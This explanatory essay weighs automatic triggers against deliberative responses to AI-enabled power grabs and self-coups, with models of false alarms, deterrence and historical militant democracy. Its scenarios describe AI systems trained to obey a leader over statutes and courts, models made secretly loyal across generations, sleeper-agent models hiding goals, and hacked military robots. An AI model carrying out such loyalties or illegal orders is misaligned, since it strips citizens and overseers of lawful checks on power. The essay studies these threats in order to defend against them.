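# Should responses to AI-enabled entrenchment be automatic or deliberative?

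## The question and the terms it uses

In politics, entrenchment means making one's hold on power hard or impossible to reverse lawfully. Constitutions let legislatures impeach leaders, courts strike down orders, and voters remove governments, but these remedies take time. Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence fear that a leader or small group with the right AI systems could entrench themselves before the remedies begin to work. Some therefore argue that a state should decide its responses in advance and have them take effect automatically on a set signal, without a new vote or ruling. Critics doubt that anyone can define the signal well enough or trust whoever acts on it.

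In a hypothetical case, a legislature begins a long summer recess. In the first week, the head of government orders the police command, the tax office and the electoral commission to replace their senior staff with AI systems, and he calls the order an efficiency programme. Engineers in his office have trained the systems to follow his instructions even when they violate a statute or a court order, and nobody outside the office knows this. In the fifth week, he announces that the coming election will take place two years late. The system that replaced the election commissioner removes the date from the calendar, whereas a human commissioner might have refused, resigned publicly or called a journalist.

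The postponement is a self-coup, an elected leader's unlawful seizure of powers that belong to other institutions (here, the legislature's power to set election dates). The entrenchment began earlier, with the staffing order, which removed the people whose refusal could have undone the postponement. The whole episode is AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power through its control of AI systems. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, uses almost the same definition in her post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*.

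Plenty of self-coups have involved no AI, and power can concentrate without any coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Hadshar imagines a United States where elections continue as before, but AI systems run by large technology companies steer the choice of candidates and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy behind the scenes. Democracy does not end on any single day in this scenario, which is a problem for anyone who wants its end to trigger an alarm.

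Stead and Hobbs use a stricter definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They call a case extreme when AI enables a few actors to acquire power, those actors use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. One mechanism they list closely fits the recess case. Heads of state have historically needed a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, but loyal AI systems could take over the coalition's work. The definition is useful for describing what to fear, but it would not work as a condition for acting, because no response could succeed by the time a case met it. A response has to target entrenchment while it is still in progress, when there is less evidence.

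### The parts of a trigger

A deliberative response is a measure that a legislature, court or other body adopts after weighing the case at hand. An automatic response is one that lawmakers set in advance and that takes effect when a specified condition is met, without a new decision on whether to act. An automatic response is a form of pre-commitment, which means binding oneself now to a later course of action so that it is hard to abandon.

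The trigger is the rule that links the condition to the response. For example, the hypothetical country's constitution could require the clerk of the legislature to recall its members within 72 hours if AI systems take over more than a tenth of the senior posts in the police command or the electoral commission within thirty days. An all-party committee could cancel the recall by a two-thirds vote. The recalled sitting would end after 21 days unless the members extended it.

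| Part | In the example | Where human judgment can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator: the observable quantity or event that serves as a sign of entrenchment | The share of senior posts that AI systems have taken over | Someone decides which posts are senior, and whether a system has taken over a post if an official still signs what it drafts |
| Threshold: the level at which the indicator counts | A tenth, within thirty days | Very little with a number; a great deal if the text says "a substantial share" |
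| Executor: the person, body or machine that declares the trigger met or carries out the response | The clerk | The clerk has to accept the count, and can stall |
| Action: what then happens | Recall of the members | The members decide what to do once they sit |
| Override: the way to stop it | A two-thirds vote in committee | The vote is a judgment from start to finish |
| Expiry: when it lapses | After 21 days | The members choose whether to extend |

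"Automatic" is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a program reads the payroll, compares two numbers and sends out the summons by itself. At the other, a law says a minister may act once he "finds" that a threat exists. Such a law looks like a trigger, but the minister still decides whether to act. Most real designs would fall between these extremes, and a designer can make one part more automatic than another.

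A good way to place a design on this scale is to ask what happens if nobody acts. Under an ordinary emergency power, nothing happens. A statutory default is a rule written into a law that takes effect by itself if officials miss a deadline. Under such a rule, the measure goes ahead unless its opponents stop it. People can still deliberate, but deliberating past the deadline doesn't by itself delay the measure.

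The example also shows that automatic and deliberative responses can be combined, since the recall is automatic and its sole purpose is to start deliberation.

### Four things a response might do

How much automation is tolerable depends heavily on the action being automated, because every trigger will eventually raise a false alarm by firing when no entrenchment is under way.

Summoning a body to meet is the mildest action. If a harmless payroll reform triggers the recall clause, some legislators lose part of their holiday and the government is embarrassed for a week. But a summons stops nothing by itself, and members who find the building locked learn only that something is wrong.

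A freeze holds a situation as it stands for a set period. For example, ministries might stop installing AI systems and keep the staff they were about to dismiss. This gives a court or legislature time to decide, but it also halts lawful business. A freeze that comes late preserves whatever the leader has already taken.

Other responses withdraw a resource, such as money, data or the computing power on which AI systems run. The essay *Rapid fire governance* argues that the US Congress should be able to suspend payments for the executive's computing power quickly, although Congress would still make the decision. Withdrawing a resource can disable a power grab, whereas a summons only reports it, but if the alarm is false, the withdrawal can also disable a tax office or an air defence system.

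A response can also punish a person, by removing them from office, disqualifying them or seizing their assets. A mistaken punishment harms someone who has done nothing wrong, and a later apology may not undo a lost election. Making the punishment automatic also gives rivals a reason to set off the trigger on purpose. A strong argument for an automatic summons therefore provides only weak support for automatic removal from office, and anyone who defends "automatic responses" in general needs to say which action they mean.

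### The argument from speed

The case for acting without a fresh decision runs as follows.

1. AI shortens the time between the start of a power grab and the point of no return, the moment after which a response no longer reverses the entrenchment.
2. Legislatures and courts do not speed up to match.
3. Responses that arrive after the point of no return fail.
4. So a state must fix its responses beforehand, in a form that takes effect without a fresh decision.

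Some arithmetic helps to show what this argument can and cannot deliver. Call the time between the start of a power grab and its recognition by those able to respond the detection lag, and the time between recognition and a decision to act the deliberation lag. Carrying out the decision takes time as well. A response works only if

detection lag + deliberation lag + time to carry out < time to the point of no return.

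In the recess example, with invented numbers, the point of no return might come at the end of week six. The legislators recognise the danger only in week five, when the leader postpones the election. They need two weeks to gather and vote, and the measure takes another week to carry out, so they finish in week eight and fail. An automatic response to the postponement skips the two weeks of deliberation and takes effect in week six, just as the point of no return arrives. But if somebody recognises in week two what the staffing order means, ordinary deliberation finishes in week five and succeeds without an automatic trigger.

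An automatic response removes the delay caused by deliberation but not the other delays. It shortens detection only if its designers chose an early indicator, and harmless events are most likely to set off early indicators. The argument for automatic responses is strongest when the power grab is quick. If the point of no return comes after four weeks, even legislators who noticed in week two would act a week too late, while an automatic response to the same sign would take effect a week early.

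Premise 2 is a prediction, and policy could make it false, for instance by giving legislatures and courts their own AI systems. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether a particular power grab has a point of no return. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she is generally sceptical of claims that a regime will last forever, though she thinks even ten years of extreme concentration of power would be bad enough to be worth preventing. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the three premises. They imply that a state will lose if it waits for a power grab before deliberating, but it could still have acted earlier to make the grab impossible or much slower.

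There are three objections to the argument as a whole. First, the indicators are open to dispute, because a leader who replaces officials to entrench himself may produce the same figures as one who does it to save money. Second, the executor may be captured, meaning that the actor it is there to restrain controls it. Third, fast measures against political actors are dangerous in themselves, since a mistaken or deliberately staged alarm can bring down a lawful government.

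### Who has raised the worry

Hadshar's December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi has the clearest short statement of the worry about speed. Qureshi asked why the vast majority would not prevent power from concentrating in this way, given that almost nobody wants it to. Hadshar answered that checks and balances have "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds and human capability levels", and that they may not keep working once somebody adds vast amounts of AI labour to the system. Qureshi's written introduction to the episode describes the result as law, elections and strikes that still exist on paper but no longer have much effect.

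Hadshar then gave two reasons why people might fail to coordinate. The first is that "maybe it will be too fast", especially in a sudden power grab that follows an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever better successors. The second is that people may not understand what is happening, because events move quickly or because the powerful have better AI tools or are actively hiding things. The speed argument draws on the first reason. Poor understanding lengthens the detection lag, and a trigger does little to shorten it if the actor can also falsify the indicator.

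Hadshar does not claim that everything depends on an explosion. A company that secretly builds a robot army would need one, she says, but a head of state who fills the government and the military with personally loyal AI would not, and could buy the systems from several competing firms. When Qureshi objected that military procurement is notoriously slow, Hadshar replied that this worried her more, because a military that has adopted technology slowly for years has no practised way of vetting it carefully when competition suddenly forces it to speed up. She conceded that human institutions would be able to respond in time if the world kept to business-as-usual speeds, but she doesn't find those speeds plausible.

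Stead and Hobbs also describe several speeds at which an actor may gain an advantage in AI. It may happen gradually, as a small lead compounds; rapidly, through an intelligence explosion; or instantaneously, if the actor hacks AI systems, gives them specific loyalties, or seizes control of them by policy or force. The speed argument fits the rapid and instantaneous routes. On the gradual route, there may be ample time to deliberate but no obvious occasion to start. *Rapid fire governance* focuses on the faster routes and suggests that a month's delay in responding to an executive armed with AI might equal years of democratic subversion. This is a conjecture about relative speeds, and the case for urgency depends heavily on whether something like it is true.

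These writers mostly don't advocate automatic triggers. Asked what she would do, Hadshar listed AI tools that help people make sense of events, procurement rules for government AI, transparency about what companies and governments are doing, wider access to computing power, and good AI systems for legislators, judges and investigative journalists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends "establishing institutions and policies now", such as spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries. These are early safeguards, which work all the time instead of starting at a threshold. They aim to keep anyone from getting into a position where the outcome would depend on speed. In the recess case, a procurement rule against AI systems that obey one man over the law could have blocked the efficiency programme in its first week, if somebody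 had enforced it.

One of Hadshar's recommendations falls near the border between automatic and deliberative responses. O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed law-following AI, systems trained to refuse to break the law. Such a system in the electoral commission would have immediately refused to remove the election date, without consulting anyone. That response is fast and fixed in advance, but the AI itself judges what the law requires, so it matters who trained it.

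Early safeguards can also do harm. Hadshar's example is audits that search AI models for secret loyalties, which make it harder for a company to stage a coup but may also weaken companies as a check on an abusive government. More government oversight of AI companies has the opposite defect. Qureshi called this a problem of who watches the watchmen. It is the same problem as the captured executor, but at an earlier stage.

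Acting early still requires foresight. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that putting AI into government involves many design choices, that Congress cannot easily anticipate them all or settle rules for them in advance, and that relying on the executive's good faith is equally unwise. Anyone who drafts a trigger faces the same difficulty, but it is greater for some triggers than for others. A drafter who wants to recall a legislature needs to foresee only that something will look wrong, while one who wants to shut down the right AI systems and leave the others running would have to know years ahead which systems those will be.

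## What theory says about binding oneself in advance

### When automatic action makes a difference

An automatic response removes only the time spent deliberating, so it makes a difference only to power grabs of a certain speed. Suppose responders need 21 days to recognise a power grab, 60 days to deliberate and 2 days to carry out a decision. An automatic response then finishes on day 23 and a deliberative one on day 83. These figures, and those in the calculations below, are illustrative, not estimates.

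| Point of no return | Automatic response | Deliberative response |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 23 | Too late | Too late |
| Between day 23 and day 83 | In time | Too late |
| After day 83 | In time | In time, and with a chance to catch mistakes |

Automation helps only in the middle row, a window that lasts 60 days because deliberation takes 60 days. Faster detection moves the window earlier without lengthening it. If people recognised the grab in 7 days, for example, the window would run from day 9 to day 69. Faster deliberation shortens the window, so if a legislature could decide in 10 days, it would run only from day 23 to day 33.

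People who expect AI to make power grabs extremely fast should worry about the top row. If a grab becomes irreversible in two weeks, a trigger that takes three weeks to detect it fails, just as a parliament would. The argument from speed therefore supports automatic responses only when they can act before a grab becomes irreversible. For faster grabs, it supports early safeguards instead. Detection may also take longer than three weeks, though that is an empirical question. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the law often notices concentrated algorithmic power only after design choices have already reshaped institutions.

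### The price of false alarms

Suppose that real entrenchment begins in 1% of years, and that a trigger catches 90% of real cases but also fires in 5% of the other years. Over 10,000 years of government across many countries, there would be 100 real cases, and the trigger would catch 90 of them. It would also fire in 495 of the other 9,900 years, so only 90 of its 585 firings, or about 15%, would be correct. A single country would get a false alarm roughly every 20 years and a correct alarm roughly every 110.

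That doesn't settle the matter, since people keep smoke alarms that mostly go off because of toast. What matters is how much each kind of mistake costs, and what would have happened if the same firing had only started a debate. A simple model needs seven quantities:

- *p* is the share of firings that are correct.
- *B* is the benefit of stopping a real case.
- *C* is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
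- *e* is the chance that the executor carries out the response in time when the trigger is correct.
- *f* is the chance that the executor carries it out when the trigger is false.
- *s* is the chance that deliberation acts in time in a real case.
- *r* is the share of false alarms that deliberation stops.

Each firing of an automatic response is worth *peB* − (1 − *p*)*fC* on average. If the firing only starts a deliberation, it is worth *psB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*. Subtracting one from the other gives the net gain from acting automatically:

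*pB*(*e* − *s*) − (1 − *p*)*C*(*f* − 1 + *r*)

The left-hand term is the value of the extra real cases automation stops, and the right-hand term is the harm from the extra false alarms it acts on. Suppose the executor always obeys (*e* = *f* = 1), and deliberation is in time for half of the real cases (*s* = 0.5) and screens out nine in ten false alarms (*r* = 0.9). Automatic action is then worthwhile only if *B* exceeds 9.9*C*. The table shows how that multiple changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

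| Assumption | *B* must exceed |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.9*C* |
| The executor carries out only 70% of correct triggers in time | 24.75*C* |
| Deliberation is in time for 80% of real cases | 24.75*C* |
| The trigger fires in 1% of harmless years, not 5% | about 2*C* |
| Real entrenchment begins in 0.1% of years, not 1% | 99.9*C* |

An automatic summons could pass most of these tests, but automatic removal from office would have difficulty passing them, because wrongly removing an elected leader may be nearly as bad as failing to remove a usurper.

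The two rows with 24.75*C* match because only the gap between *e* and *s* matters, and it is 0.2 in both. Unreliable executors and a quick legislature therefore both weaken the case for automatic action. If *e* falls below *s*, automatic action is the worse choice however large *B* is. A captured executor is worse than a lazy one because he blocks the correct triggers, which restrain his patron, but carries out the false ones, which hit his patron's rivals, so *e* falls while *f* stays at 1. Executors have also failed in practice, including some who were not captured.

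The weakest part of the model is its assumption that entrenchment attempts and error rates stay the same whatever the law provides. A leader who knows the law may give up his plan, find a way around the trigger, or set it off on purpose.

### Deterrence by tied hands

An automatic response may deter a would-be usurper even if it is never triggered. Before acting, he has to guess whether legislators will resist, and they may back down to protect their careers or avoid violence. If they have already given up that choice by making the response automatic, he has less reason to expect them to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling saw a paradox here, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

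*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Schelling's line and examines how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It takes the term "tying hands" from the political scientist James Fearon, which means creating a future penalty that applies only if a commitment is broken. The paper is about a promise of restraint between states, whereas a trigger against a self-coup is a threat within one, but both face the same difficulty. The penalty has to outweigh what even an aggressive actor expects to gain, and overwhelming AI capabilities could make that gain enormous while leaving no one able to punish the actor.

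In a domestic version, a leader gains *G* if his power grab succeeds and loses *P* if the response stops him, which happens with probability *q*. The threat deters him only if *qP* exceeds (1 − *q*)*G*, or equivalently if *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *P*). The response must therefore work more than half the time if the prize equals the penalty, and more than 90% of the time if the prize is nine times the penalty. Automation raises *q* by removing the chance that legislators lose their nerve, but it cannot raise *q* above *e*, the share of correct triggers that executors carry out in time. If *e* is 70%, the threat deters only leaders for whom the prize is less than about 2.3 times the penalty.

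Patell and Guest are therefore more interested in measures that don't depend on later punishment. A state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, although the sums might have to be huge. It could also try to make the forbidden act impossible, for instance with AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, and they stress that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably or how to prove to outsiders that they will. They also point out that a leader who doesn't want to dominate anyone today may want to once it becomes possible, so his good record is weak evidence of how he will behave then.

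Binding oneself is also harder than deterrence theory implies. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, observes that the conditions that make a commitment hard to abandon usually make it hard to adopt as well. If a simple majority can enact a trigger, a simple majority can also repeal it, and a leader strong enough to threaten the state may well control that majority. Constitutions sometimes avoid this problem, because a simple majority may be able to adopt one even though amending it later requires much more support.

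The timing of adoption matters too. Sánchez-Cuenca discusses the political scientist Adam Przeworski's argument that the pressures that lead governments into bad decisions also lead them into bad commitments. A legislature that already depends on the leader's favour could write a trigger that exempts him and then make it very difficult to repeal. But a government that has felt such pressure before can still make a good commitment once the pressure has passed. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of a king who knows from past wars that he will be tempted to seize his subjects' money in the next one, so in peacetime he gives up the power to seize it. Similarly, legislators would do best to adopt a trigger when nobody knows whom it will restrain.

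### Staying below the threshold, or setting it off

The recess clause imagined earlier is triggered if AI systems take over more than a tenth of certain senior posts within thirty days. A patient leader could hand 9% of those posts to AI systems every thirty days and replace nearly all the officials in eleven months without triggering it. The clause would still partly succeed, because a plan he could have carried out in a week would take most of a year, leaving time for ordinary deliberation. But he could also avoid the clause with almost no delay by leaving the officials in their posts and requiring them to sign whatever the AI systems draft. A drafter should therefore look for indicators that an actor can avoid only by slowing down or by giving up something he needs.

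Evasion also makes the trigger harder to justify. If it cuts the share of real cases that the trigger catches from 90% to 30%, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, *B* must exceed 29.7*C* instead of 9.9*C*. A secret threshold would be harder to evade, but outsiders could not check whether the executor had applied it honestly.

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Germany for the United States, surveyed Europe's laws against fascist parties and found both evasion and provocation. He recounts that after Czechoslovakia banned subversive parties in 1933, German nationalists there regrouped as an ordinary party under Konrad Henlein. The party kept strictly to the law and won the support of almost 70% of the country's German population in 1935. Loewenstein thought the ban had worked because it kept the party from becoming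 a private army. But it did little to change the party's aims, and in 1938 Hitler used Henlein's demands as a pretext for taking the Czechoslovak borderlands.

Fascist movements used provocation by marching through districts where most residents hated them, so that their opponents would start the fighting while the marchers claimed their right of assembly. A rule that automatically penalised whoever struck first would have helped the marchers. In the AI case, a rival might forge staffing records so that a lawful government appears to have crossed the threshold. If the response is removal from office, the forger will have used the law to carry out a coup. A leader could also trigger the response himself on harmless occasions until the public got tired of it and the legislature repealed the rule.

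### Militant democracy

*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937) makes one of the best-known cases for preparing a democracy's defences in advance. Loewenstein described fascism as a technique for taking power and not a real ideology. Fascists claimed the freedoms of speech, assembly and election, used them to make democratic government unworkable, and obeyed the law until they were strong enough to ignore it. By then, he wrote, repression by the state "usually comes too late and is paralyzed by fear of civil war". He concluded that democracy had to become militant, which meant restricting the rights of those who would use them to destroy it.

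He thought the right time to pass the laws was shortly after Germany went National Socialist in 1933, and that countries that waited had found it harder to subdue movements that were already established. The laws were a form of pre-commitment, but they were not automatic. Most avoided defining a subversive party and left the decision to the government, in some countries with an appeal to a high court. Czechoslovakia's law let the government dissolve any party it considered a danger to the republic. The response could be quick because a single body, the executive, made the decision.

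Loewenstein wrote that even the best statutes were ineffective without loyal officials to apply them. In the spring of 1932 an emergency decree banned political uniforms in Germany, but the state governments had to enforce it, and their politics differed too widely for them to do so. The ban lasted less than two months.

In Loewenstein's own examples, the outcome depended heavily on who held the powers. Finland passed laws against the Communists under pressure from the semi-fascist Lapua movement, and when the Lapuans turned to rebellion, the government used the same laws to crush them. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed extremists of every kind in 1933. Nine months later he destroyed the Socialist party, which was loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. In Estonia, President Konstantin Päts used newly enlarged presidential powers in 1934 to suppress a fascist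 movement that had hoped to use them itself. He then governed with almost unlimited authority through a single party. Loewenstein called this the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods and expected it to be temporary. But Päts had not restored free party competition by the time of the Soviet occupation in 1940, and historians now commonly describe his 1934 actions as a self-coup.

The three cases are strong evidence against the idea that emergency powers are safe because their purpose is defensive. Finland did well because its government gave up the role of emergency ruler, and no clause in the statute could make it do that. Loewenstein might have replied that a democracy that does nothing also dies, with Germany as his evidence. But in the end he recommended a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy, at least for a transitional period, and Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained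 or militant*, argues that Loewenstein's model can itself harm democracy.

### Ulysses and his crew

The usual image for pre-commitment comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among students of politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he notes that many writers have described constitutions as a people's protection against its own predictable lapses, and he quotes Spinoza's seventeenth-century version. Spinoza held that ministers who refuse a king's unlawful command are still obeying him, because the fundamental laws are his permanent decrees.

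Elster once held a similar view, suggesting in 1979 that an electorate that cannot recall its representatives between elections is protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. He disowned the idea in *My Most Regretted Statements* (2017), writing that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and added that even Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

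Seip's remark fits most proposals for triggers. A legislature that writes a rule against self-coups gives up the option of ignoring one, but the rule mainly restrains the head of government. Sánchez-Cuenca says that a commitment that binds only other people is simply an exercise of power. That doesn't necessarily make it wrong, since criminal law binds other people too. But defenders of a trigger can't appeal to the leader's consent, so they have to show that the rule is fair to whoever holds the office, including a leader they like.

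The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the analogy on different grounds. He was responding in part to Holmes (1988), whose *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* defended constitutional limits as restraints that a democratic community places on itself. In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and his book *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron argued that Ulysses is one man who knows his own mind and knows that the Sirens' song will disorder it, whereas citizens disagree about rights in good faith and with clear heads, both when they adopt a constitution and for long afterwards. A later majority that wants to change the rules may have reconsidered the question rather than lost its judgment, and binding it lets one side of a continuing argument keep winning. Waldron also pointed out that a constitutional court, unlike a rope, exercises judgment, so people who hand a question to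 judges are submitting to someone else's opinion.

An automatic trigger is closer to the rope than a court is, which partly answers the complaint about judges. It doesn't, however, resolve disagreement among citizens, which is often greatest over the early indicators that leave enough time to act. Almost everyone would be alarmed if a leader cancelled an election indefinitely, though a postponement can be innocent, as when Britain's parties agreed to put off a general election during the Second World War. But reasonable people will dispute whether replacing senior officials with AI systems is good management or the start of a power grab.

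Waldron's respect for later majorities, however, assumes that they can still meet, argue and vote. He should therefore have little objection to a trigger that only summons the legislature, since it protects their ability to do so and leaves every other question open. Permanent disqualification from office would trouble him a great deal, because it decides the disputed question and takes it away from voters. *Ulysses Rebound* defends constitutional pre-commitment by arguing that people can be committed to something they did not choose. If that is correct, a trigger may bind later citizens who never voted for it, but they may still have good reason to think it a bad one.

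Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an adapted lecture that shares Elster's title, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since their captain asks first to be tied up and later to be released. Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008) adds that Ulysses must first persuade his men that he won't punish them for disobeying. Likewise, if the head of government orders the clerk in the recess case not to send the summons, the clerk needs to know that the statute takes priority and that he won't be fired for following it.

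Sánchez-Cuenca explains the risk of making the clerk independent. Lawmakers who control an executor tightly can make him do whatever they want at the time, so delegating to him doesn't bind them. Giving him real autonomy makes the commitment believable, but it also lets him turn his powers against them. Sánchez-Cuenca's example of a tolerable compromise is American trade policy in 1934, when Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half for three years, after which he had to ask again. Narrow powers with an expiry date limit the damage an independent executor can do, and an official who can only summon the legislature has very little power to abuse.

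### Speed and the executive

Arguments from speed have a long history in constitutional theory, and most of them favour the executive. William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), traces this to assumptions about time in the classic doctrine of separation of powers. In that doctrine, legislatures make general rules for the future and need time to deliberate, courts judge past events, and the executive deals with the present. When economic and social life speeds up, the executive seems best suited to govern, and legislatures give it more and more discretion. Scheuerman regards this as a danger to liberal democracy.

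Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of the diagnosis but worry far less about it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that Congress and the courts cannot keep up with a modern crisis because they act late and know less than the executive. Congress quickly gave the executive broad authority after the September 2001 attacks and again in the 2008 financial crisis. Posner and Vermeule think legal limits on the president are weak and that politics is the main restraint. Presidents need public support, face elections, and often have to earn trust by accepting limits on themselves.

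That reassurance would be weakest in an AI-enabled power grab. Political restraint depends on people whom a leader has to persuade or at least keep on his side, and in the recess case he has already replaced many of them. Posner and Vermeule may be right about 2001 and 2008, but they were not writing about a leader who could govern without those people.

The argument for automatic responses starts from the premise that AI moves too fast for parliaments, but this kind of premise has usually served to expand executive power. A head of government can accept it and conclude that he needs emergency authority over AI systems, to use at his own discretion. Päts and Dollfuss also acted quickly against real threats. People who want triggers conclude instead that nobody should have that discretion, because the decision is already written into law. In practice, this requires that the people who declare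 the trigger met, carry out the response and decide on an override all be outside the executive's control. But in most countries the executive runs the police, the payment systems and much of the government's computing.

Some responses need less help from the executive than others. A delegated power or a programme's funding can lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If nobody acts, the executive loses authority, whereas under the laws that Loewenstein admired, the government gained authority by acting. Officials still have to treat the power as lapsed and stop obeying orders issued under it. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that rules, unlike physical devices, hold only as long as people believe that they do.

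## How fast AI could let a group entrench itself

The argument from speed begins with the claim that AI shortens the time between the start of a power grab and the point of no return. Nobody has yet observed an AI-enabled power grab, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of scenarios, measurements of how quickly AI systems improve, and a few incidents that show how long people took to notice what an AI system had done.

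### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out detailed scenarios involving AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors stress that these systems would have to be far more advanced than anything available in April 2025, but add that many researchers and company leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

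A leader with an AI workforce loyal to him personally could seize power without slowly winning over soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers' reluctance helped defeat a declaration of martial law. The AI workforce would also help him keep power, because strikes and civil disobedience are much less effective if AI systems can do the strikers' work.

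Putting such a workforce in place would still take time, because people have to buy the systems, connect them to each ministry's records and dismiss the staff. Much of this happens in public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and must put his directives first. The press objects, officials resign, and the judiciary has to decide whether he may go ahead. Forethought doesn't say how long this takes, but such a dispute could easily last for months, which would leave time for ordinary deliberation if enough people understood what was at stake.

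Forethought's military scenario is harder to catch because nobody has to be planning a coup at the start. During a crisis with a rival power, officials hurriedly buy robots to replace soldiers. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but the technical specification doesn't make clear which comes first. If the head of state issues an illegal order, perhaps years later, some of the robots may carry it out because of that gap.

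AI models with secret loyalties would also shorten the work of infiltrating an army. A human conspiracy would have to recruit agents throughout the army one by one. The head of an AI company who had already replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until an army unknowingly bought loyal models for its weapons. The slow steps are training each generation, passing the army's tests and waiting for the army to buy. The plot could take years from the first act of sabotage, but outsiders might see the first sign of it only a day before it succeeded. A trigger that responds to visible events would then have almost no time to work, however quickly it fired.

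This scenario has some experimental support. Forethought points to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide their true goals until they could act on them. These demonstrations show that a model can conceal a goal, but not that a loyalty would survive several generations of training and an army's own tests.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI systems to itself. Executives or officials might demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity, and outsiders might never hear of the decision. The group could then use AI to search the constitution for legal weaknesses, or to develop weapons without a large human staff who might blow the whistle. The weapons would still have to be manufactured and tested. Hacking into robots the army already owned would avoid the manufacturing, so this is probably the fastest of Forethought's paths, but it would require the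 army to have deployed many autonomous weapons and secured them badly. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### A year's thinking in a day

Forethought suggests that an advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. It also estimates that if AI systems use computation as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working about five times as many hours as a human employee. Both claims are projections about future systems.

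Even if the projections are right, a plot would speed up by a smaller factor than the thinking behind it. Suppose a 100-day plan involves 60 days of thinking, such as drafting orders and writing software, and 40 days of steps that happen at a human or physical pace, such as deliveries and court hearings. If AI does a month's thinking in a day, the 60 days shrink to two, and the whole plan takes 42. If AI does a year's thinking in a day, the thinking takes about four hours, but the plan still takes slightly more than 40 days, so making the AI twelve times faster saves less than two days.

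Once thinking takes so little time, a plotter gains far more by cutting out the slow steps than by thinking even faster. The loyal workforce and the hacked robots therefore matter more to the argument than any figure for thinking speed, because the workforce removes the need to recruit and the robots remove the need to manufacture.

In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI labour starts to rival human labour in research, they expect technological progress to accelerate so much that a century's worth could take place in less than a decade.

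MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. In their version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The speedup matters because people still think and learn at their usual pace, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. They also compare it to a century that unfolds at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

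MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of a fixed schedule from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because a rule requires the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They expect AI advisers to help people decide faster, but only up to the limits set by human brains and institutions' schedules.

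This supports the premise that legislatures and courts will not keep pace with technology. It is weaker evidence that they will fall behind a particular usurper, who is also limited by human thinking speed and physical delays. The comparison of slow citizens with fast technology applies to him too, unless he hands decisions to AI systems and his opponents don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the acceleration to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving quickly and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments moving less. Running a ministry likewise involves plenty of work that can't be done in a simulation.

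### Elections and the slow route

Elections run on a fixed schedule, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that very fast progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a four-year term would contain forty years of change at today's pace, as if people had voted in 1985 and not again until 2025.

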